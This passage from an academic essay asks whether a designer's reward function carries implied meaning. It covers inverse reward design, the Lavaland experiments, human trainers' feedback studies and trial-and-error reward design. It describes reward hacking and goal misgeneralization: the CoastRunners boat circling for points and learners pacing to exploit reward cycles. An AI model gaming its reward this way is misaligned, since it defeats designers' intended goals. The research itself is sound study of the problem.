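Now suppose the training map had a shortcut through lava, worth +1 to Alice if lava is harmless and −1 if it is harmful, while going round is worth 0. The proxy that ignores lava sends Rob through it, and the other sends Rob round. If lava is harmless, Alice chooses the proxy that ignores lava with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 2.72/3.72, or about 0.73. If lava is harmful, she chooses it with probability e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁰) = 0.37/1.37, or about 0.27. When she chooses it, Rob's belief that lava is harmless rises to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.27) = 0.73.

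| Training map | Chance that Alice ignores lava if it is harmless | Chance if it is harmful | Rob's belief that lava is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lava | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Short cut through lava | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

If Rob assumed Alice was more skilled, with β at 5, its belief would rise to 0.99. If Alice couldn't write a lava penalty, her reward function would leave out lava in either case and Rob's belief would stay at 0.5, just as "some" doesn't imply "not all" when the speaker can't say "all". The map without lava is like the case where the speaker has looked at only two of the three apples.

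The normalising constant also stops the robot from favouring objectives that put a high value on everything. Suppose that, if lava is harmful, Alice also gains 2 points on every path. The short cut is then worth −1 + 2 = 1 to her, the same as if lava were harmless, so a robot that compared only the exponentials would keep its belief at 0.5. But she gains those 2 points whichever proxy she writes, so they can't explain her choice. With the constant, the chance that she ignores harmful lava is e¹/(e¹ + e²), which is still 0.27, and Rob's belief is still 0.73. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that adding the same amounts to the features of every path doesn't change the robot's conclusions.

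When training contained no lava, though, the inference alone doesn't keep Rob away from it. If a short cut is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, it is worth 0 on average, the same as going round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have Rob plan cautiously. It draws a set of possible weights from its posterior (its beliefs after the inference) and picks the path with the highest worst-case reward across them. The short cut could be worth −1, while going round is worth 0, so Rob goes round.

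This weakens the comparison with implicature. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" comes to believe that not all of them are. Rob forms no view about lava, so it has not inferred that Alice implied "and stay off the lava". It avoids lava only because its builders told it to be careful when unsure.

### The environment the designer had in mind

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the boat race as a case in which earning points coincides with winning when the designer writes the reward, but later environments contain loopholes. However, the OpenAI boat found its loophole in the game it was training on. If M̃ is that game, including the lagoon, their model gives the wrong answer.

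Suppose the team wants the robot either to race or to collect points for their own sake, and can reward either the score or finishing. Rewarding the score leads to circling, and rewarding finishing leads to racing. The team values the behaviour it wants at 1 and the other at 0. With β at 1, a team that wants a race rewards the score with probability 0.27, and a team that wants points does so with probability 0.73. A robot that starts with equal priors and is rewarded for the score will therefore assign probability 0.73 to the team wanting points, which gives it good reason to circle.

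The model does better if M̃ is the game as the team pictured it, with boats hitting targets on their way round the course. Both rewards then lead to racing, and the robot stays at 0.5. The formal definition allows this because it defines M̃ as the world in which the designer believes the robot will act. But the context then comes from what she had in mind, which the training software doesn't record, so somebody would have to tell the robot which parts of the game she had considered.

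### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass, lava and targets. Their training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and their test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. In four conditions, they compared a robot using their method with a literal robot that planned with the proxy, measuring how often each touched lava on the test maps.

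| Condition | What the robot could detect | What went wrong in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | The type of each cell, including lava | Lava appeared for the first time |
| Reward hacking | Readings from two sensors that agreed in training | Lava looked like grass to one sensor and like a target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with no indicator for lava | The proxy gave lava an arbitrary value |
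| Classifier features | The same 50 numbers, with a proxy based on a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and targets | The classifier put lava in one of those three categories |

In the first two conditions, the researchers picked the proxy at random. In the other two, it assigned +1 to targets, +0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass. To turn these values into a reward on raw observations, they fitted a linear formula to 1,000 examples of the three safe terrains.

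The robot couldn't calculate Z(w) exactly, because each proxy in the sum requires solving a separate planning problem. The researchers tried two approximations. One used a random sample of proxies. The other was based on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The robot worked out how it would behave in the training environment under the proxy, then treated that behaviour as β demonstrations by the designer, with a higher β when it assumed the designer was more reliable.

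With inverse reward design, the robot avoided lava that it drove into when it took the proxy reward literally, and it went less often to cells that looked like targets to only one sensor. The results were similar when the robot had only raw observations and no indicator for lava. Many rewards that penalised lava's readings fitted the training behaviour as well as the proxy did, so cautious planning kept the robot away.

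Classifier features were much harder for every method. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for a target. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to use a linear reward on the raw numbers to explain behaviour based on the classifier's categories, and also find where that reward was uncertain. This is a significant weakness, since a classifier is a realistic way for a designer to define a reward.

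Planning also worked substantially better when the robot chose the worst weights separately at each step rather than one worst set for the whole path, probably because no single sample had to contain the worst case for every type of terrain. Cautious planning also needs a reference point. If engineers rescale the features so that one action always scores 0, the robot will choose that action unless the alternative is better under every set of weights it is considering. This rescaling doesn't affect a robot that maximises expected reward. One solution is to give the starting state a value of 0 under all the weights, which makes a very uncertain robot tend to stay where it is.

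Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The robot can't infer an objective that its prior leaves out, and they considered only linear rewards. If the features were the colour values of each cell, for example, probably no linear reward would capture what Alice wants. Cautious planning also keeps the robot away from unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. The model treats the designer's errors as independent, but real designers may repeat the same kind of mistake. No human designers took part, so the experiments show how well the robot does if designers behave as they do in the model.

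### Tests with people, and questions for the designer

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked people to design rewards in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. The designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the robot treats them as evidence of one objective by multiplying their probabilities. If Alice ignores lava on two maps that both have the short cut, Rob's belief that lava is harmless rises to 0.73²/(0.73² + 0.27²), or about 0.88.

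In one study, 30 people used sliders to set rewards for five grid worlds, either one world at a time or all together. A second study used a robot arm. Averaged over both studies, setting rewards for one environment at a time took 51.4% less time than setting them for all environments together, and the resulting rewards had 69.8% less regret in new environments. Regret is how far the robot falls short of the best possible result.

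These results support reading each reward in light of its environment. But the participants were not expressing wishes of their own. Ratner and colleagues showed them the path that the true reward would produce and asked them to design a reward that led to it, so that there would be a correct answer to compare with. The study therefore shows that people can choose rewards that work in a given environment and that a robot can learn from those choices, but not that the participants meant to tell the robot anything.

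Even when the environment is known, a designer's reward may leave her wishes unclear. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) imagine Alice writing a reward for an assistant that books flights. She likes low prices but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. When she rewards only low prices, the assistant picks a $6 flight over the $7 nonstop flight she wants. She adds a penalty for stops, and the assistant then picks the right flight. She thinks she has finished, but she has forgotten overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly chose one. Mindermann and colleagues point out that even a person who knew only that Alice dislikes stops would struggle to say whether she would take a cheap overnight flight. It is hard to maintain that her reward implied a preference that a competent human couldn't work out.

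Their solution is for the assistant to ask Alice to choose between two rewards that both ignore stops, one of which would book a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her favourite, but choosing the second reveals that she dislikes flying overnight. Asking her to compare imperfect options can reveal much more than asking only for her favourite, because three rewards have three possible favourites but six possible rankings. In simulations, asking about small sets of randomly chosen rewards led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions.

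A real designer could answer such a question to inform the machine, which would make the exchange more like a conversation. But Mindermann and colleagues simulated the answers with the formula from inverse reward design, so the simulated designers favoured whichever reward worked best in training. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) uses the same kind of question, asking which reward in a small set best "incentivizes the desired behavior".

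### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent research also finds that the training environment affects what a robot can learn about someone's aims, but much of it uses evidence other than a written reward. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that demonstrations in one environment mix information about the reward with information about that environment. Their method teaches a robot with several kinds of feedback in several environments. It led to substantially lower regret in new environments than teaching uniformly with the same amount of feedback.

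*GIFT* (2026) gives the example of a robot that sees someone keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop. The robot may learn to avoid laptops, when the person meant to keep liquids away from things that water could damage. *GIFT* tries to base the learned reward on this broader intention. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) also studies goals that lead to similar behaviour in training and different behaviour later, but addresses the problem through the choice of training environments. In grid worlds, methods that chose environments by regret were more robust than methods that varied them at random, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

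*IR³* (2026) works in the opposite direction from inverse reward design. It compares a language model before and after training on human feedback, and reconstructs a reward that would explain the change. This could help reveal what the training encouraged, but someone would still have to work out whether the designers wanted it.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the proxy is independent of the environment once the true reward is known, which would rule out using the environment as context. Alice would then be as likely to leave lava out of her reward when the map is full of it as when the map has none, so the map wouldn't help Rob interpret her reward. This assumption doesn't fit a designer who changes her reward after watching what the robot does, but it may fit one who writes a general rule without thinking about any particular environment.

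### Rewards, instructions and shoes

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the same reasoning to many other things people do. They treat each as a choice c from a set of options C, and link each option to robot behaviour through what they call a grounding function, ψ. If r is the reward the person has in mind, the probability of her choice is

P(c | r, C) ∝ exp( β · E[ r(ξ) ] ),

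where the expectation is over the paths ξ that ψ assigns to c. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer r.

| What the person does | What else she could have done | The behaviour assigned to her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an instruction | Give another instruction | Every path that fits the instruction, with equal probability |
| Writes a proxy reward | Write another proxy | What the robot does in training with that proxy |
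| Switches the robot off | Leave it running | The robot stays where it is |
| Punishes the robot | Reward it | What she had expected the robot to do |

Jeon and colleagues say that their treatment of instructions is "in fact equivalent to the rational speech acts model". They give the example "Do not go into the water". A robot could obey this by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so.

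Suppose the person can say either "Don't go into the water" or "Stay still". She wants the robot either to reach a goal by a dry path or to stay still, and the robot considers each equally likely to be what she wants. The behaviour she wants is worth 1 to her, and the other is worth 0. "Stay still" fits only one behaviour, but "Don't go into the water" fits both, so its expected value to her is 0.5 whichever behaviour she wants.

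With β at 1, a person who wants the robot to reach the goal says "Don't go into the water" with probability e⁰·⁵/(e⁰·⁵ + e⁰), or 0.62. A person who wants the robot to stay still says it with probability e⁰·⁵/(e⁰·⁵ + e¹), or 0.38. After hearing this instruction, the robot raises the probability it assigns to the person wanting it to reach the goal from 0.5 to 0.62.

This has the same structure as the rational speech acts model, except that the speaker aims to produce good behaviour rather than to give the listener accurate beliefs, as in the usual version. Sumers and colleagues make the same change in their own model and describe it as moving from an epistemic framework to a decision-theoretic one. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) note in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* that speakers in the rational speech acts framework can pursue any utility function, so the equivalence holds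 for the framework in general. But the two kinds of speaker can choose different words, as the simulations with exaggerated and false messages showed.

The equivalence also doesn't show that a written reward has implicatures, because the same formula covers behaviour that isn't communication. Jeon and colleagues distinguish information that people communicate on purpose from information they "leak". If someone has lined up her shoes by the door, a robot can use the formula to infer that she likes them tidy, even though she wasn't trying to tell it anything.

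Punishment by a human trainer is more like a remark. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how its performance compares with what they expected. In their model, a −1 is therefore evidence that the trainer preferred the behaviour she expected, which a robot would miss if it treated the −1 only as a quantity. But she might be expressing disappointment to the robot or just pressing a button to change its behaviour.

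### Inference or implicature

In the model, Alice writes her reward for a robot that will optimise it as written, not for one that will recognise why she chose it. Rob therefore uses her choice only as evidence, and on Grice's account, evidence alone isn't enough for an implicature.

Defenders can reply that the speaker in the rational speech acts model also addresses a literal listener, choosing her words by what someone who knows only their conventional meaning would believe. The equations don't represent any intention meant to be recognised, yet linguists use the model to explain implicature. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* states that its pragmatic listener is "equivalent to inverse reward design" when it knows the speaker's horizon. So if expecting a literal audience disqualifies Alice, it should also disqualify the person who says that some of the apples are red.

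This is a good reply to anyone who relies on the equations alone, but it may only show that the rational speech acts model leaves out part of what makes something an implicature. When linguists apply the model to "some", they already know that the speaker is talking to another person and expects that person to understand "not all". The literal listener is a step in their calculation, and they needn't suppose that the speaker believes he exists. Alice, by contrast, does expect a literal optimiser. The two also differ in that the literal listener forms a belief about the apples, the subject of the message, while the literal optimiser forms no belief about what Alice wants.

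Inverse reward design doesn't need a person to choose the reward. A program could try every available proxy on the training maps, measure the results against some objective and keep the best, much as Singh and colleagues did with their 3,240 functions. With a high β, the designer formula would describe this search well, and a robot could infer the objective from the winning proxy, even though no one chose that proxy to tell the robot anything.

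A designer who did write a reward to tell Rob something would be one level further up in Milli and Dragan's terms, because she would be adjusting her behaviour to a robot that already reasons about designers. But Rob would miss some of her most obvious hints. Suppose her training maps contain no lava, but she still writes a penalty of 100 for touching it. A colleague who read her code would conclude that she wants the robot to avoid lava, because she would otherwise have had little reason to mention it. Rob's belief would stay at 0.5, as if she had left lava out, because the penalty doesn't affect behaviour in training.

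Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build this into their method. They argue that rewards that lead to similar behaviour in training should be equally likely "regardless of which one the designer actually specified". This keeps Rob from reading too much into an omission, but it also keeps Rob from asking why Alice bothered to mention lava, the question Grice's hearer would ask.

Lin and colleagues measured how much a listener can miss by considering only the behaviour that someone asks for. If a customer asks for "the JetBlue flight" when she could have called the same flight "the expensive flight", she suggests that the airline matters to her. The researchers paired people to play a flight-booking game in which one player had to convey assigned preferences. They collected 2,568 messages over 813 games, then tested how often different models could use the messages to pick the best flight from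 new sets of three.

| What the model learned from | Best flight chosen |
|---|---|
| The flight the customer asked for | 52.8% |
| What her words suggested about her preferences | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

Inverse reward design is like the first of these models because it learns from a reward only through the behaviour the reward produces. The players knew that their partner had to learn their preferences, which gave them a reason to choose informative words. Someone who writes a reward for a literal optimiser has no such reason, so we may be able to infer less from her choice of numbers.

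Rob could take Alice's hint if it assumed she was also thinking about later maps. Suppose it assumes she gives half the weight to the training map, which has no lava, and half to a later map with the lava shortcut. With β at 1, a lava penalty then raises Rob's belief that lava is harmful to 0.62. But if she leaves lava out of the reward, the same reasoning raises Rob's belief that lava is harmless to 0.62, and Rob might drive into it.

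Alice's colleague avoids this problem because he knows that people often forget to mention things but rarely mention them by accident. If Rob also assumed that Alice forgets about lava nine times out of ten, an omission would raise its belief that lava is harmless to only 0.51, while a penalty would still raise its belief that lava is harmful to 0.62. Rob can't learn how often designers forget from the training maps, so it would have to work that out from what it knows about designers.

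## The designer's choices as context

To judge what an omission means, Rob needs to know how designers choose rewards. Much of the research on this is about people who watch a learner and reward or punish it one step at a time. These trainers come closer to speaking to the learner than the CoastRunners team did, because they give each reward in response to something the learner has just done.

### Two ways to take a sweet

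*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of parents who give their two-year-old son sweets for using the toilet. He might conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get sweets, or that it must be the right thing to do, since his parents rewarded it. He will probably use the toilet again in either case, so his behaviour doesn't show which conclusion he drew or which one his parents were counting on.

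Ho and colleagues describe a learner of each kind. The reward-maximising learner treats feedback as a quantity to collect, as Q-learning does. The action-signalling learner treats feedback as evidence about π*, the behaviour the teacher wants. After a history h of states s, actions a and feedback f, its belief is

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

Each factor after the prior is the probability that the teacher would give that feedback on that action if she wanted π*. In the simplest version, she rewards actions that match π* and punishes the rest. The formula has the same form as the pragmatic listener's, with the teacher as the speaker and her feedback as the utterance.

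The two learners behave alike when there is only one action to learn, such as pressing a lever. They can differ when the task has several steps and the learner can return to where it started. A positive reward cycle is a sequence of actions that returns the learner to the same state with more reward than punishment. An action-signalling learner has no reason to repeat the cycle, because it treats reward and punishment only as feedback on whether each step was right. A reward-maximising learner that gives enough weight to future rewards will keep repeating it, as the boat did in its lagoon.

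### A dog, a path and a garden

Ho and colleagues used a three-by-three grid to find out which learner people have in mind. A virtual dog starts at the bottom left and has to reach a house at the top right. The correct route follows a path up the left side and along the top. A garden covers the other four tiles.

Suppose a teacher gives 1 for each correct step and −1 for each wrong one. The direct route earns 4. But the dog can also go up twice, right, down twice through the garden, and left to the start. Four of these six steps are correct, because leaving the garden for the path counts as correct, so each lap earns 4 − 2 = 2. A lap followed by the direct route earns 6. Since every further lap adds 2, a dog with unlimited time does best by repeating the lap and never going home.

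A teacher who expected the dog to maximise reward could easily prevent this. She could reward it only for entering the house, or deduct 3 points for each wrong step, so that the dog would lose 2 points on each lap. Ho and colleagues therefore reasoned that people who use rewards as incentives should avoid positive cycles, or remove them once a learner starts to exploit them, while people who use rewards as signals have no need to.

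In Experiment 1a, 39 people recruited online helped train a "school" of 24 dogs. Each dog made one move, and together the moves covered every possible step on the grid. Participants responded on a sliding scale from a mild shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. Afterwards they said whether a dog would prefer various mixtures of feedback to no feedback. For example, 35 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to no feedback.

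The researchers used these answers to judge cycles by each participant's own standards. They counted a loop through the garden only if the participant's answers implied that the dog would welcome that mixture of feedback. They counted pacing between two path tiles only if the participant rewarded the dog in both directions. By this measure, 36 of the 39 participants produced at least one positive cycle. The average net reward on the six-step loop described above was +1.20, counting treats as 1 and praise as 0.5.

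The scale mixed physical rewards and punishments with spoken ones, so participants might have used one kind as incentives and the other as messages. Experiment 1b tested this with 80 new participants. Half gave only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub and biscuit), and half gave only spoken feedback (harsh scolding, scolding, praise and strong praise). Positive cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the spoken group, so people apparently use the two kinds of feedback in much the same way.

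### Trainers who fitted neither hypothesis

Ho and colleagues also grouped the participants in Experiment 1a by their patterns of feedback. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the action-signalling hypothesis predicts. Another 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house, and punished it for entering the garden. The other eight fell into smaller groups. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier report of the same experiment by Ho, Littman and colleagues, used a different measure of similarity and found two groups of 17 and one of five. Only one participant gave feedback that would suit a reward maximiser.

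Ho and colleagues call the unexpected pattern state training. It creates an especially obvious cycle, in which the dog can keep collecting rewards by pacing up and down the path. Misunderstanding the task doesn't fully explain the pattern, since 11 of the 16 people who used it mentioned the house when they described the goal in their own words. They may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go, or assumed that it could already tell the path from the garden.

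This limits what the 36 out of 39 can show. The cycles are strong evidence that people weren't designing incentives for a reward maximiser, but they don't establish what message, if any, people meant to send. One trainer might say "good dog" to mean "that was the right way to go", and another to mean "you're allowed on that tile". A dog that took a state trainer's praise in the first sense would learn that walking away from the house was as good as walking towards it. In Grice's terms, determinacy is in doubt because a cooperative trainer could mean either.

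### Training over several days

People might start by praising everything and withdraw the praise as the learner improves, which would remove the cycles. In Experiment 2a, 37 participants trained a single dog over eight game days. The researchers had programmed the dog to improve regardless of the feedback it received, though every participant thought it was at least somewhat responsive. After two perfect days, it walked the six-step loop. In Experiment 2b, which had 41 participants, the dog had seven perfect days before the loop.

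| Experiment | Before the loop | Average net reward for the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Separate dogs, one move each | +1.20 |
| 2a | One dog, two perfect days | +0.67 |
| 2b | One dog, seven perfect days | +0.19 |

The last figure is not significantly different from zero, although participants still rewarded correct steps along the path that day. According to the earlier report, 24 of the 37 participants in Experiment 2a gave a positive total for the loop.

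The decline could mean that people were slowly correcting their incentives, but it also makes sense if praise is a message. A dog that has walked the route perfectly for a week doesn't need to be told that each step is right, so by Grice's maxims of Quantity a cooperative trainer would praise it less. The simple action-signalling model doesn't predict this decline, because in that model feedback depends only on whether the step was correct.

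Experiment 3 replaced the programmed dog with six real learning algorithms, four that maximised reward and two that treated feedback as signals. Ho and colleagues first checked that the task was possible by simulating a teacher who mainly rewarded arrival at the house and punished mistakes. This teacher eventually succeeded with all six.

In each of three versions of the experiment, with 180 participants per version, human teachers taught action-signalling learners much more successfully than reward maximisers. They taught both kinds to stay on the path, but reward maximisers often went back and forth collecting praise without entering the house. Participants saw this happen but didn't cut the rewards along the path any more than they did for the other learners. In the first version, they gave slightly more reward to algorithms that planned ahead than to those that learned by trial and error,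 although the planners were better at exploiting reward cycles.

The same pattern appeared when the dogs never moved at random and when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet. The better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the less successfully people trained it.

### Whether the trainers meant anything by it

On Grice's definition, these trainers meant something by a reward only if they intended the learner to respond because it recognised what they wanted. The experiments show that their feedback would suit a learner that works out what its teacher wants, but not that the trainers intended it to learn that way. They may have failed to foresee the loops. The questions about the dog's preferences came after training and didn't describe any route, so a participant could think that a dog would enjoy two scoldings and four praises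 without noticing that his own feedback offered that combination.

Experiment 3 makes this explanation less likely, because participants watched the dogs exploit the rewards for days. But people who didn't understand why a dog was pacing might also have kept praising it. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create positive reward cycles by mistake, and making such a mistake doesn't mean they were sending a message.

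They also accept that the two uses of reward can overlap. If rewards were arbitrary signals, people could just as easily use a shock to mean "right" and a biscuit to mean "wrong", which seems unlikely. A biscuit is pleasant as well as informative, and in this it resembles the little push that Grice's host might give his visitor.

When rewards stop, a learner who worked only for them may behave differently from one who took them as information. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) imagines a mentor who praises a student, Allen, for writing short, clear sentences. If Allen wrote that way only for the praise, he would have no reason to continue once the mentor stopped reading his work. He continues because he took the praise as information about good writing. The paper argues that feedback from other people generally works best when learners take it as information about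 the value of what they did. A trainer who relies on this needs a learner that can work out why she is pleased.

### Punishments that do no harm

A punishment can also work because the person punished understands its message, as with the trivial pay cut that Grice might take as an insult. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, tested whether people generally expect punishment to work this way. In the first experiment, people expected harmless punishments that carried a message to be as effective as harmful ones. In the second, they systematically preferred the harmless kind in some situations. In the third, they readily looked for the message in a punishment. In the fourth, they expected learning from a punishment to depend on how easily the person punished could infer its intended message.

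A reward can even suggest something its giver might not want to say openly. Ho and colleagues describe earlier research on the "praise/criticism paradox". Learners usually take praise as a good sign and criticism as a bad one, but the pattern reversed when they believed the teacher already knew their ability. Suppose a teacher who knows a pupil well praises her warmly for adding two and two. The pupil learns from the praise that she got the sum right, but she may also conclude that the teacher hadn't expected her to. If the teacher intended that conclusion, it would come very close to being an implicature.

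The pupil can draw this inference only because she has beliefs about the teacher. In research described in MIT's *Learning from punishment*, participants read about an authority figure who punished someone in an imaginary society. Before and after learning of the punishment, they rated how wrong the act was, how much the authority cared about justice, and whether the authority was selfish or biased. Their prior beliefs about the act and the authority affected how much the punishment changed their minds. *What people learn from punishment* suggests that differences in these prior beliefs could explain why disagreements about punishments last. Authorities may believe they are acting justly, while the people punished think they did little wrong.

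These studies give defenders of the comparison a good argument against the claim that rewards can never carry implied meaning, since rewards and punishments between people often seem to carry it. But the participants were thinking about social acts aimed at someone who could wonder about the reasons for them, not about numbers that a program would add to a total.

### What a trainer's silence means

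Trainers often give no feedback, which can also be informative. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, give the example of dog trainers who hand out many treats but rarely punish. When such a trainer withholds a treat, the dog has probably done something wrong. If she only punished, a lack of feedback would mean the dog had done well.

Loftin and colleagues sorted 227 online training sessions by whether trainers responded more than half the time to correct and to incorrect actions.

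| Strategy | Usual response to a correct action | Usual response to an incorrect action | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 |
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 |

Their model of a trainer has three parameters. She misjudges an action with probability ε. She stays silent with probability μ⁺ when she thinks the action was correct, and with probability μ⁻ when she thinks it was wrong. The probability that she is silent after an action that really was correct is therefore

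(1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻.

Suppose she misjudges one action in 20, and the learner initially thinks an action is as likely to be correct as wrong. If she is reward-focused, with μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9, she is silent after 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 14% of correct actions and 86% of wrong ones. Her silence lowers the learner's belief that it acted correctly from 50% to 14%. If she is punishment-focused, with the two values reversed, her silence raises it to 86%. If she is equally likely to be silent after correct and wrong actions, her silence doesn't change the learner's belief.

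Algorithms built on this model treat a trainer's feedback, including its absence, as evidence of what she wants. In the user studies, treating feedback this way let them learn from less of it than algorithms that treated feedback as numbers. The algorithms built on the model could also work out the trainer's strategy during training.

People can also change what their silence means if someone asks them to. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, asked 26 people to judge moves in Pac-Man videos by pressing one button for a correct action and another for a bad one. They were silent 30% of the time on average. After judging two videos without guidance on silence, half the participants learned that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half learned that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups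 then judged mirror images of the same two videos, so they unknowingly judged the same moves again.

The researchers gave each set of judgments to a learning agent and recorded its average score over 1,000 games.

| Source of the judgments | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People with no guidance on silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
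| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

Telling trainers that silence would count as approval made their judgments much less useful, while telling them that it would count as criticism made little difference. Each of these groups had only 13 people, and the instructions always came after the unguided session, so practice or boredom may have affected the results. Still, what a trainer means by silence depends partly on how she expects the learner to interpret it.

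The simulated teacher did worse than the unguided people because it knew only one winning strategy and criticised moves that belonged to other strategies. Human teachers could approve of several good ways to play. Cederborg and colleagues also report that people use feedback for purposes besides judging the last move, such as encouraging the learner or commenting on what they expect it to do next. Giving people a separate button for encouragement reduced these other uses.

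A written reward function gives a number at every step, so the nearest it comes to silence is a reward of zero. The designer may have chosen zero to show that she doesn't mind what the system does, or it may be the default for everything she didn't think about. A learner can discover a live trainer's habits by comparing her responses to many actions, but it can't do this with a designer who has written only one function. This is why Rob couldn't tell whether Alice had forgotten about lava.

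### Rewards written in advance

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes live feedback from a stationary reward function, which a person designs in advance. A live trainer watches each decision and responds to it, while a designer sets rewards for whole classes of situations, most of which she will never see. The function also gives the same reward for a correct step on the thousandth day as on the first, whereas Ho and colleagues' participants gradually praised the dog less.

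The designer can still watch what the system learns and revise the reward function before the next run. Booth, Knox and colleagues studied this practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). A reward that exactly matches success, such as 1 when the system completes the task and 0 otherwise, is often too sparse to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate achievements and adjust them until training goes well. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of reinforcement-learning practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error.

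Booth and colleagues found in computational experiments that a reward function can be overfitted to a learning algorithm and its settings. A function that works best for one algorithm may work badly for another on the same task. They then observed experts designing rewards and found signs of overfitting too. They used the domain of hungry and thirsty agents from Singh and colleagues' experiments.

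They also found that experts tended to judge how good each state and action was compared with the others. This is a mistake, because the algorithms maximise the sum of rewards over time. Ho and colleagues' participants did something similar when they praised each good step without adding up the total reward the dog could earn. Even people who know how the algorithms work seem inclined to write rewards as judgements of individual steps.

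Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined published reward functions for self-driving vehicles. They applied eight simple checks and found flaws in nearly all the functions. One check is to see whether the function ranks outcomes as people would, for example by rating a crash below staying parked. Another is to calculate how much risk the function allows.

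Suppose a car's reward function assigns 10 to a safe trip, −100 to a crash and 0 to staying parked. If the probability of a crash is p, driving has an expected reward of 10(1 − p) − 100p, which is positive whenever p is below 1/11. Driving therefore has a higher expected reward than staying parked even if the car crashes on 9% of its trips. The designer almost certainly doesn't consider that crash rate acceptable. She probably chose 100 because it looked large beside 10, or because the car learned to avoid crashes in simulation with that penalty. Anyone who read the ratio as a statement of how much she cares about crashes would badly misunderstand her.

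### A coefficient kept because training worked

How a designer arrived at a number affects what a learner can infer from it. Suppose she is training a boat to race, and she cares about collisions either a lot or hardly at all. The learner thinks these are equally likely. The designer can set the collision penalty at 1 or 10.

If the designer chooses the penalty to show how much she cares, she might choose 10 with probability 0.9 if she cares a lot and 0.1 if she doesn't. A learner that sees a penalty of 10 can then assign a 90% probability that she cares a lot.

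Now suppose the designer starts with a penalty of 1 and changes it to 10 only if training fails. If training fails 40% of the time because of the algorithm's settings, she ends up with 10 equally often whether or not she cares about collisions, so the learner can infer nothing from the 10. In practice, she would probably also reject some runs because the boat hit too many others. If this raises her chance of changing the penalty from 40% to 50% when she cares, the learner's belief that she cares rises only from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or 56%.

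| How she chose the penalty | Chance of 10 if she cares | Chance of 10 if she hardly cares | Learner's belief that she cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show how much she cares | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Kept the first value that trained well | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Also rejected runs with many collisions | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Inverse reward design can partly handle the last case, but it compares the chosen reward with every alternative in a large set, and a designer who stops at the first value that works has tried only a few. She never rejected the others, so her not choosing them is weak evidence.

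The designer's rejected attempts would often be more informative than the final number. If she watched the boat ram its rivals and immediately raised the penalty from 1 to 10, a colleague who saw the change could reasonably conclude that she minded the ramming. A learner that received only the final function would not see the change. A record of her revisions would help the learner as evidence of what she wanted, even if she didn't intend it as a message.

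Speakers also use trial and error, as defenders of the implicature view could point out. A politician might test ten slogans on focus groups and keep the most popular one, and the slogan would still mean something, so choosing something for its effects doesn't prevent it from having a meaning. But the slogan persuades people because they understand what the politician is telling them, while the penalty changes the learner's behaviour without having to be understood. The case for implicature is weaker because the designer judged the penalty by whether training worked, which gave her no reason to care whether the learner could recognise her intention.

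### Choosing examples for a program

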